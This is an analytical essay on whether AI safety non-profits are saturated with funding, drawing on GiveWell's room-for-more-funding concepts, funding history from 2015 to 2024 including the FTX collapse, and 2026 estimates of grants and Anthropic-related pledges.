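# Do AI safety organisations have more money than they can usefully spend, and what should donors do?

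## What it would mean to have too much money

AI safety organisations are non-profits that try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. They study how AI systems go wrong and how people might keep control of them, draft and argue for policy, and train newcomers to the field. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also employ safety researchers, but pay them from their own budgets. The non-profits rely mostly on donations. FAR.AI, which does research and helps the wider field grow, announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and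 Cari Tuna. According to rough figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave more in 2025 than all the other listed funders combined.

For about ten years, some donors have argued that AI safety organisations already have all the money they can use, and that further gifts should go elsewhere, for instance to research on slowing ageing. The argument has more force now that the large funders are giving more and, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a new group of donors is on its way. A donor with $1,000 or $10 million wants to know whether the gift would do more good in AI safety or outside it. Expecting money to be plentiful is not enough to answer that. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* forecasts that good opportunities will soon run out, and therefore advises donors to give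 now, before they do.

### Saturation, surplus and backlog

"Too much money" can mean at least three things, and it helps to give each its own name:

- *Saturation*: an organisation cannot spend the next dollar at all.
- *Surplus*: the organisation can spend the next dollar, but that dollar would do more good outside AI safety.
- *Backlog*: donors have pledged more money to the field than the field spends in a year.

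Saturation is the most literal of these. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017), it appears as a curve that climbs with each dollar up to some level of funding and then runs flat. The strict version is so harsh, the paper adds, that probably nobody believes it. Something close to it can still hold for a single organisation with full reserves and no one to hire, while a second organisation down the road turns away good projects for lack of cash. The first is saturated, yet the field has neither a surplus nor a backlog. (If *every* AI safety organisation were saturated, a surplus would follow almost automatically, since nearly any outside use beats no use. The two ideas come apart because organisations differ.)

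An organisation can have too much money even if it has decent uses for every dollar, because the next dollar could do more good elsewhere. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to save lives in another field, an organisation can end up with a surplus without changing anything it does. This can happen even if nobody has pledged a dollar beyond this year's spending. GiveWell (2021), a US charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, planned to hold back about $110 million that year, although GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to poor households, could have absorbed far more. GiveWell held back the money because it expected to find uses several times better within a few years. It was comparing uses in different years rather than different causes, but the same reasoning applies.

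A field can have a large backlog of pledged or unspent money and still have good uses for more. Suppose donors have pledged $50 billion to a field that spends $1 billion a year. That would cover fifty years of spending, but the pledges may consist of shares that their owners cannot yet sell. Meanwhile, an organisation with an excellent plan may be unable to meet its payroll, and the next dollar would do a great deal of good there. A backlog can also become a shortfall. In 2021, GiveWell forecast $560 million of available funds against $450 million of needs for that year, and $960 million against $1.5 billion for 2025, though it said it had little confidence in the numbers.

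The main change since 2025 is the size of the pledges, which is evidence of a backlog. The advice to give outside the field requires a surplus, and inferring a surplus from a backlog takes an argument about what the next dollar would do.

### Room for more funding

GiveWell assesses *room for more funding*, its term for how much more money an organisation or field could use productively in a given period. On this view, donors need to consider how extra money would change a charity's activities, as well as whether its programme is outstanding. GiveWell argued that the surgery charity Smile Train was short of surgeons rather than money. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible. The case was less clear in Haiti in 2010, where the needs were dire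 but many of the obstacles were logistical problems, such as a blocked port, that money alone would not fix.

Asking charities whether they have enough money doesn't help much, because GiveWell almost never met one that said it did. So from late 2009 GiveWell asked them what they would do at several levels of total income, and later compared their plans with what happened. One charity, VillageReach, showed that it could use several million dollars over six years. By early 2011 donors had met its short-term need, and it could use about $1.4 million more over the following years.

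The method uses an organisation's marginal return instead of its average return. The *average return* is all the good the organisation does divided by all the money it spends. The *marginal return* is the good done by the next dollar, which the Centre for Effective Altruism pictures as the slope of a curve of good done against money spent. Organisations tend to do their best projects first, so the marginal return usually falls as funding grows, and the forum entry *Room for more funding* warns that a donor who extrapolates from past averages will expect too much. An exception is a small group that may have to reach a certain size before it can do anything useful, in which case the next dollar does more good than the average dollar. When returns do fall, they usually fall gradually. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues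 that talk of "funding gaps" leads people to imagine a steeper drop than the evidence supports.

Room for more funding also depends on the *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar that funders will accept. GiveWell measures its bar in multiples of the good done by giving cash to very poor people. Its 2021 page gives the example of two malaria programmes that need $5 million each, both eight times as good as cash, and a cash programme that could take $20 million. The room for more funding is $10 million if the bar is eight, and $30 million if it is one.

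GiveWell's bar was about eight in 2021 and ten in mid-2024, and GiveWell (2026) puts it at six as of May 2026. One reason it gives for changing the bar is how much money it expects to have, with more money allowing a lower bar. A report that a field has "no room for more funding" may therefore mean only that it has none at this year's bar. Coefficient Giving compares bars between institutions, and it expected its 2026 gifts to bring GiveWell's least valuable grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own bar. Any such figure for AI safety depends much more on judgement, because no one can count the catastrophes that did not happen.

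### Short of money, short of people

An organisation is *funding-constrained* when its main obstacle is a lack of money, and *talent-constrained* when its main obstacle is a lack of suitable people at pay it could afford. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that an organisation can be short of both money and people, or of neither, although people often treat the two constraints as opposite ends of one scale. It can be short of both if its plan calls for many expensive specialists. It can be short of neither, as several organisations reported in a 2018 survey, because it lacks managers' time or a clear idea of what to do next. The word "talent" is also too vague, because the missing person is usually someone quite specific, such as a machine-learning researcher who also understands the alignment problem (how to make AI systems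 pursue the goals that people intend), and a hundred clever applicants may not include one.

An organisation that is short of people can sometimes attract them by offering higher salaries, so more money can still help. But 80,000 Hours points out that fairness may oblige the employer to raise everyone's pay. If ten people earn the same salary, and it takes 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh, hiring that person costs about twice the old salary once the other ten get the same rise. Higher pay may also fail to attract some of the people an organisation wants, because they do not care very much about money.

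### When another funder would have paid

A gift can also pay for excellent work and change very little, because someone else was about to pay for it. This is called *displacement*, when one gift leads another funder to give less to the same recipient. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares it to a wedding list. If a great-aunt buys the toaster, the next guest can buy something else.

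When a donor pays for something another funder would have paid for, that funder spends the money on its next choice, and the donor's real effect is whatever that choice achieves. GiveWell has estimated this effect for a malaria programme in two places. It sees a 20 per cent chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65 per cent chance in Togo, that one of two large malaria funders would step in if GiveWell did not pay. It values those funders' alternative use of the money at about 14 per cent of the malaria programme's value. On these figures alone, a dollar keeps about 83 per cent of its value in Sokoto and about 44 per cent in Togo. When a reader asked where such probabilities come from, a staff member answered that they are necessarily subjective guesses. In AI safety, where one funder outweighs the rest, much of the guessing is about what that funder would do.

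Displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from 2014, describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can keep their money for something else, so each gains by waiting and saying nothing. GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, dealt with this by announcing the foundation's grants before most individuals made their gifts for the year, so that a small gift added to the total.

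Another remedy is "splitting", in which the large funder commits to a fixed share of the gap, say half, and leaves the rest to others. A small gift then adds its full amount this year. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) explains that an unfilled gap may carry over to next year, when the large funder will fill half of what remains ("funging" is jargon for displacement). Suppose a fifth of any leftover need lapses each year because the moment for it has passed. A gift of $100 then covers $20 of need that would have lapsed straight away, $8 that would have lapsed a year later, $3.20 the year after, and so on, for a total of about $33. The large funder would eventually have paid the other $67.

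A donation can attract other money as well as displace it. According to Manifund's bulletin, Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's main donors, offered $10 million to the first round of a new grantmaking scheme, Lightcone Commons, on condition that others put in $10 million. Donors who met that condition could claim only part of the credit for Tallinn's money, since he would presumably have spent it on something else otherwise. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 and persuades a government to add $5,000, which together save 1,000 lives. Because the government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, the charity gets credit for 750.

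### A gift of $100,000

A hypothetical organisation has 40 staff, a budget of $10 million a year, 18 months of reserves ($15 million) and two posts it has failed to fill. A donor sends it $100,000, which is 1 per cent of its annual budget, or just under four days of spending.

The gift will not fill the posts, because the organisation has already budgeted for both salaries and has the money in the bank. Earmarking the gift for the vacancies does not help either, because the organisation can then move the money it had set aside for them to something else. If the average salary is $150,000, giving the present staff a 10 per cent rise in the hope of attracting two more people would cost $600,000 a year before either of them arrived.

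But suppose the current staff are ready to run an experiment that needs $100,000 of rented computing time and no new hires. The board won't let reserves fall below 18 months of spending, so the experiment has to wait for new donations. The difference a gift makes then depends on whether another donor would have funded the experiment anyway.

If no one else would pay, the experiment happens because of the gift, and the donor can take the credit for all of it. (A sceptic might reply that a board with $15 million could surely spare four days of reserves. If it would have given way by the spring, the gift has bought a few months and not an experiment.)

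If a large funder would have covered the gap, the experiment goes ahead with or without the donor's gift, and the gift lets the funder spend its $100,000 on its next-best grant instead. If that grant does half as much good per dollar, the gift achieves half of what the donor supposes. If the grant goes to malaria nets, then that is in effect what the donor has bought, despite meaning to support AI safety. If the donor thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the funder would have paid, and that its next grant is half as good, the gift's expected value is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 68 per cent of the experiment's value.

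The average cost of a study doesn't show this difference. If the organisation produces 20 studies a year, each costs $500,000 on average, so an extra $100,000 would seem to buy a fifth of a study. In fact, it buys a whole extra experiment in one case and no extra work at this organisation in the other.

### From the donor to the result

A donation goes through several stages before it does any good. The donor has to part with the money, which may take years if the wealth is in shares. A grantmaker, someone who finds and assesses projects on a funder's behalf, then has to choose where it goes, which is slow work. Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 closed in April, and the fund published its recommendations at the end of September. The organisation that receives the money decides whether to spend or save it, and there have to be people who can do the work.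 Finally, the work has to make a catastrophe less likely, which even competent research can fail to do. A backlog builds up among donors and grantmakers, while saturation occurs at the organisation and its staff. Whether there is a surplus depends on the work's effect on the risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest stage to measure.

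## Earlier claims of a surplus and what followed, 2015 to 2024

Since 2015, people close to AI safety have said several times that the field had more money than it could use. Enough time has passed to compare those statements with what happened next.

### A billion-dollar pledge and a missed target, 2015 to 2017

OpenAI started as a non-profit in late 2015 and announced $1 billion in funding commitments. According to OpenAI (2024), co-founders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which together made up roughly a seventh of the announced sum. OpenAI published these figures while Musk was suing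 it, so it had a motive to make his share look small. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk faced questions about the pledge in court. He had made quarterly donations and paid rent on an office until, he said, he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

OpenAI meant to use the $1 billion to build advanced AI as well as make it safe, so counting it all as money for safety research would also have been a mistake. By early 2017, OpenAI had concluded that the computing power needed to build advanced AI would cost billions of dollars a year.

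Grants for safety work itself were much smaller. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had recently made a number of grants, and that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given over $5 million to set up a research centre at Berkeley. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were also building safety teams. Cotton-Barratt thought this newer work, which had ties to mainstream AI research, was short of talent and capacity rather than money. He expected it to keep growing for at least a year or two.

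He gave to AI safety anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group in Berkeley working on the mathematical foundations of alignment, had been developing a pipeline of recruits and had just missed its fundraising target. An extra dollar would probably change how much work it did in the coming year. He guessed this favoured MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone allocating money, compared with someone allocating labour, though he was very unsure of the number.

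MIRI's funding shortage in late 2016 was small. When it asked for $750,000 in September, it had seven technical researchers, a budget of about $1.75 million and around 14 months of spending in reserve. By the end of October, 251 donors had given $589,248, and later gifts made up the remaining $160,000 by 22 December. MIRI still described itself as fairly funding-constrained, because gifts in December and January would affect how many people it hired over the next two years. But it did not expect donations beyond $1.25 million to change its plans for 2017 much. A $100,000 gift could therefore have made a difference that winter, but most of a $5 million gift would have stayed in the bank.

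People argued more about whether MIRI deserved the money. Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000 for a year, but compared the work it reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Cotton-Barratt thought this was unfair, partly because laying the groundwork for a new field is slower than filling in the details of an old one. A critic commenting on MIRI's appeal found the review worrying, and bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more highly. It did, and the critic paid. An organisation's room for more funding depends partly on what funders think of its work, and the largest funder's opinion of MIRI's work had improved by the next review.

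In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), Peter McCluskey wrote that lots of money was going to newer organisations while donations from MIRI's usual supporters stagnated. He doubted that most of the newcomers had a good enough strategy to spend it well. He attributed the stagnation to tribalism, saying that MIRI's supporters had been keener to give when mainstream AI researchers dismissed its concerns, and lost some of their energy once the two sides began to agree. If he was right, MIRI's funding shortfall had little to do with what another dollar could achieve there.

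Spending on AI safety grew severalfold within three years of 2016, despite that year's shortage of talent. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019. The two estimates come from different organisations with different methods, and the 2019 figure covers only spending linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

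### More money than projects, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, nearly a hundred times the funding gap it had struggled to close in 2016. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which McAleese left off his chart of the field's funding because it was so much larger than everything else.

That year the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz helped to distribute $9.6 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. The fund's method comes close to measuring marginal returns directly. For each applicant, every recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do, the most money the applicant could use, and how fast the value of each extra dollar falls in between. Software then takes the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 at a time to the applicant each one rates highest at that point.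 Recommenders can also hold money back for a later round.

Mowshowitz, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, concluded that the round arguably had "Too Much Money". Any one recommender in charge of the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of worthwhile grants, and they almost managed to spend it all only because they pooled their choices. An applicant mostly had to persuade someone that a grant was better than doing nothing. He acknowledged the counterargument that far larger sums could pay for things nobody could then attempt, even if each dollar achieved less.

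Even then, smaller grants were harder to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small groups, including people retraining for AI safety work, was short of money while another grantmaker had plenty. Its report *May 2021* (2021) forecast spending of $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. To help fill its funding gap, it applied for $1 million to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

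The sums became much larger in February 2022, when the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund. According to the EA Forum's entry *Future Fund*, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. AI safety was one of several causes it supported. A forum user asked what the fund would add, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than projects. The fund replied that it was trying out new ways of finding and launching projects.

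One of these was regranting, which *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes as a way to reach some of the best opportunities, which large funders don't know about. The fund gave 21 part-time grantmakers budgets that typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend in about six months. It set aside more than $100 million for the trial, and about $31 million of that had gone out by the summer. It also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications across all its causes and led to 69 grants, an acceptance rate of 4 per cent. A funder with figures like these can accurately report that money is plentiful, even though most applicants conclude that it is scarce.

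A 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong showed the same confusion. A parent whose gifted son could not find an internship took this as evidence that money was short, since a well-funded field would be competing to hire him. Another commenter pointed out that organisations also need staff time to recruit, train and supervise people. A third claimed that at least $10 billion could straightforwardly be spent on AI safety, and that any organisation held back by money should ask Open Philanthropy or FTX. This commenter listed no projects. The figure seems most likely to be a guess at the donors' wealth, and FTX ran out of money within months.

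### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and warned in a letter that the fund might be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised, according to a summary by Binance (2022), another cryptocurrency exchange. The fund had made around $100 million in grants in its nine months.

McAleese estimates that about $32 million of this went to AI safety between February and August, including $5 million to the research organisation Ought and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. He left out later grants, because recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August as part of the bankruptcy. The estimate may still be too high if FTX did not pay all the grants it had announced.

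The legal aftermath lasted much longer than the fund. FTX sued Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, written in late 2024, Mowshowitz reports that the lawsuit made it very difficult for Lightcone to raise money until it settled, and that the settlement also cost a lot.

FTX's collapse also affected organisations that had never taken its money. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, announced a pause on most new commitments in its programmes on the long-term future, including AI risk. Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants, most of them likely to be small. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, but said it would hold them to the same standard as everyone else and expected that standard to rise.

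The pause ended in January 2023. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained why Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar for funding. It had more projects to choose between, the community it funded had grown, and its rate of spending had been rising. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also poorer because Meta's share price had fallen. While FTX was paying for some projects, Open Philanthropy could spend its money on others. When FTX failed, many of the projects FTX had been funding came back to Open Philanthropy for money.

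People who had just changed careers were probably among the worst hit, since many lived on short-term grants and had little finished work to show a more demanding funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many such grants, was also short of money. Longterm Wiki puts the fund's shortfall after the collapse at roughly $450,000 a month. That figure has had only a partial, automated check, but it would be large for a fund that gave out $6.67 million in 2023.

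One forum commenter argued that if the weakest fifth of the projects FTX had funded did not merit support, they should close, perhaps with a three-month grant to help staff move on. On this view, part of the new shortage came from projects that had been funded only because standards had been so low.

### Plenty and scarcity again, 2023 and 2024

McAleese estimated that, of the funders that remained, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million, or roughly $80 million in total.

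His other figures are less certain. He estimates that four AI companies spend $32 million a year on internal safety work, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of each company's safety team, multiplied it by typical pay, and doubled the result to cover other costs. Two grant schemes backed by AI companies add $20 million, though the companies had announced that money rather than spent it. Including academic research and individual donors, everything he lists comes to about $145 million.

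Marcus Abramovitch (2023) said in a discussion of his post *My Donations 2023* that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival, including AI) had more money "than we currently know what to do with". He did not think many of the organisations were fundamentally short of money, and said several could be much more frugal with about the same results. This is a claim of surplus in the strict sense, because he was comparing the next dollar there with the next dollar for animal welfare, where he sent most of the $29,000 he gave away that year. He had some basis for the claim, as he also directed grants to projects on the long-term future through Manifund, but he gave no figures and named no organisations.

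In the same year, a contributor to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Here's where CEA staff are donating in 2023* (2023) saw worthwhile non-profit projects struggling to get funded. Both observations could be accurate, because a few organisations can hold most of a field's money while projects elsewhere run out. In a comment on McAleese's estimate, one reader had the impression that the Future of Life Institute did not know how to spend its fortune and would spend far less than $30 million in 2024.

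Mowshowitz became a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund again in 2024, which makes his case the nearest thing to a repeated measurement. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, reports more than twice as many applications as in 2021, of consistently higher quality, and nearly all from organisations that wanted to expand. His own decisions controlled something like $1 million. In 2021 he had been able to fund everything he thought was good enough. This time he knew that his share would run out before he had paid for even the applications he was most enthusiastic about. (Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours drew up a list of funding gaps in AI safety that same year.)

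The contrast is partly due to changes in the procedure and in Mowshowitz's own views. By 2024 an applicant normally needed at least $10,000 from a preliminary round of grants before the recommenders would consider it, which removed many weak proposals. Mowshowitz had also come to believe that very powerful AI might arrive soon, so he saw less reason to save money for later. Some applicants may have asked for large sums because his 2021 post had told organisations that doing so would get them more money, though he tried to correct for this by marking down inflated requests. None of these changes explains why he ran out of money before he ran out of strong applicants. He also mentions that other major funders were withdrawing from entire areas, which would have left more good projects looking for support.

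### How long the claims lasted

The broad claims of a surplus were soon out of date. Mowshowitz's verdict on 2021 held for about a year, until FTX failed, and the $10 billion comment held for a few months. No single event disproved Abramovitch's remark, but within a year someone with a similar view of the applications had reached the opposite conclusion. Cotton-Barratt's judgement has held up better, perhaps because he claimed only that certain kinds of work were short of people at the time and that one named organisation could use more money over the coming year.

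Claims of scarcity also go out of date. MIRI closed its 2016 funding gap within two months of the fundraiser and received a very large sum five years later. In 2024 it was seeking more than Mowshowitz's entire allocation.

A sudden increase in promised funding is weak evidence of a lasting surplus, partly because much of the money may never arrive. OpenAI's donors gave about a seventh of what it had announced, and the Future Fund, which had talked of granting up to $1 billion, granted about a tenth of that. In both cases the field depended on very few people, whose wealth or willingness to give could disappear quickly. FTX's money vanished in 2022, the same year Meta's shares fell, so having two large donors protected the field less than it seemed to. The wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff is far greater, but it also depends heavily on the value of one company.

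Money can arrive in a week, but a new organisation needs a founder, a plan and a year or two of work before it can use several million dollars well. A grantmaker looking for projects just after a windfall will therefore find too few. Some of the people drawn in by the windfall will later start organisations that will need funding every year, whether or not the original donor is still giving. The field's growth between 2021 and 2024 fits this pattern, although public alarm about AI after 2022 would also have brought in new people.

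None of this proves that the extra money did much good. A field can spend any budget by funding weaker work, and the value of each additional dollar may have fallen steeply as funding rose from about $9 million in 2017 to $80 million or more in 2023. Of the people cited here, only Abramovitch directly compared the next grant with a specific use of the money outside the field, and he preferred the outside use. Donors who left AI safety for ageing research may have sent their money somewhere better, even if they were wrong to expect AI safety funding to remain plentiful.

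## How much money is being spent and how much is promised

Donors will probably give between $1 billion and $2 billion to AI safety in 2026. The amount they have promised to give eventually could be $20 billion or $100 billion. Nearly all of the promised money is in the shares of two companies, and most of the people who own those shares have not said what they will fund.

### What donors give in a year

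The table uses the rough figures in Manifund's bulletin, which dates from the summer of 2026.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
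| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |
| Sum of the rows | $541M | $1,780M |

Longview mainly advises rich donors, so most of its figure is money those donors give on its advice. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit, and BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that started making grants in 2026. The table leaves out two small funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, at about $10 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, at about $3 million. With them, the totals come to roughly $0.55 billion and $1.8 billion.

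In the table, giving more than triples in a single year. This is probably an exaggeration, partly because the 2025 figures look too low. Coefficient Giving's $400 million covers only the public grants of two of its funds. A second tally, which uses a narrower definition of AI safety, includes a forecast of about $1.6 billion for 2026 and an estimate that giving has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. That would put 2025 at around $1 billion, nearly twice the total in the table. Grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish may explain much of the gap.

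The figures in the 2026 column are forecasts. Longview's website showed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. The $350 million comes from doubling the difference, which assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. It may not, because large gifts tend to arrive irregularly. Macroscopic's $100 million is a plan it mentioned in a job advertisement. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants and plans to give $1 billion across all its causes this year. The $250 million is a guess at how much will go to its "AI resilience" programme. That programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so a strict count of AI safety spending would be lower.

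Some money also appears twice. If Coefficient Giving makes a grant to BlueDot and BlueDot passes part of it on, both rows include that part. The effect on the total is small, since the five smallest rows add up to only $80 million in 2026 and removing all of them would lower it by less than 5 per cent.

The total depends much more on Coefficient Giving's forecast $1 billion, which would equal what it reportedly gave to all its causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare. There is some support for the forecast. The second tally puts Coefficient Giving at $1.2 billion, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot because it wants to spend faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. But only the finished list of grants can confirm the figure.

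Despite these doubts, giving has very likely grown fast, even on pessimistic assumptions, although nobody can say whether it tripled. If Coefficient Giving repeats its 2025 figure, Longview moves nothing after June, and the OpenAI Foundation stops at $130 million, the 2026 column will still total about $890 million, over 60 per cent more than the 2025 column.

### Companies and governments

The table leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies. Outsiders can only guess what these teams cost, partly because it is unclear what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, for example, makes it safer but also makes businesses more willing to buy it. McAleese's 2023 estimate for four companies is too old to use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter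 of 2026 as $16.96 billion. If Anthropic spent 1 per cent of that on safety research, it would spend about $170 million in three months, more than any funder in the table except Coefficient Giving gave in all of 2025.

None of this money goes to non-profits. It matters to donors mainly because a company may already be funding the kind of research they hope to support.

Governments also pay for safety work, chiefly by funding academic research and by running institutes that test new models for dangerous abilities, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. This spending is not part of the $1.8 billion. Its total would be much larger if it included all research on making AI reliable, rather than only work on catastrophic risks.

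### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Canelakes (2026) reports in Fortune's *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later.

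Anthropic's promised donations have four parts, each valued by multiplying its number of shares by the share price. The table also includes February's share price to show that most of this value is recent.

| Part | Shares | At $25.91 (February 2026) | At $87.64 (23 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.34 billion | $35B | $118B |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $22B | $74B |
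| Company match on staff gifts | about 550 million | $14B | $48B |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $6B | $21B |
| Total | about 3 billion | $77B | $261B |

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so at November's price the total is worth about five months of all American giving.

The founders' pledges are the largest part. Each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. Early in 2026, Transformer valued the seven pledges at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned 1.8 per cent of the company and Anthropic's valuation at the time, $380 billion. By May the valuation was $965 billion, and the same method would have given about $97 billion.

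Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives a total of 16.9 billion shares, which makes each founder's stake about 1.4 per cent. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' combined holdings at about $99 billion at May's price, which made the 80 per cent pledge worth about $79 billion. At the offer price in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The increase came from the higher share price, as nobody had promised any extra shares.

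Staff pledges work differently because Anthropic matches them. It gives three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each given by staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. About half the staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at a share price of $95, staff have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

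These figures imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each share given, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must belong to the longer-serving group. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If all the pledges come from the half who have joined the scheme, the average pledge is nearly $9 million a person before matching.

Anthropic has given 5 per cent of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright. The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund is meant to support work that increases AI's benefits for humanity, and may also pay particular groups of people directly. Its first announced commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Some of the fund's money may reach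 AI safety organisations, but Anthropic has not said how much, or when the fund will start paying out.

### Early investors and the OpenAI Foundation

Some early investors in Anthropic were already AI safety donors. KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

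That stake may matter a good deal to Coefficient Giving's future budgets. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion and said this was nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth, which would put his fortune at around $10 billion. Spending $1 billion a year on AI safety alone would use that up in ten years, ignoring investment returns, and Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes. It could keep spending at its 2026 pace for much longer if the Anthropic shares are worth several billion dollars and the non-profit that holds them supports the same work.

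The OpenAI Foundation owns 25.8 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at the company's spring 2026 valuation of about $850 billion. That is nearly twice the value of the Anthropic founders' pledges at November's price. Unlike the pledges, this wealth doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, because the foundation already owns the shares. But the $1 billion it plans to give in 2026 is less than half of 1 per cent of its stake, and that money has to cover life sciences, the economic effects of AI and support for communities as well as AI safety. For now, the foundation's yearly budget matters more to donors than its wealth.

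### What donors have given so far

The largest gifts to date appear to be the staff's. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October the company matched them with about 28 million of its own, at a cost of $2 billion according to Protos. Depending on how many of the donors qualified for the higher match, the employees themselves must have given somewhere between 9 million and 28 million shares, worth about $0.7 billion to $2 billion at the same price. The match so far is only about a twentieth of the number of shares that Anthropic has reserved. (Other shareholders bear the cost, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes as a surprise in the figures that Anthropic showed to investors.)

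A gift of shares may still take years to reach a working charity. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no legal deadline for passing the money on. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of these providers, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations of donors. He may well be right, but his business benefits if people believe him.

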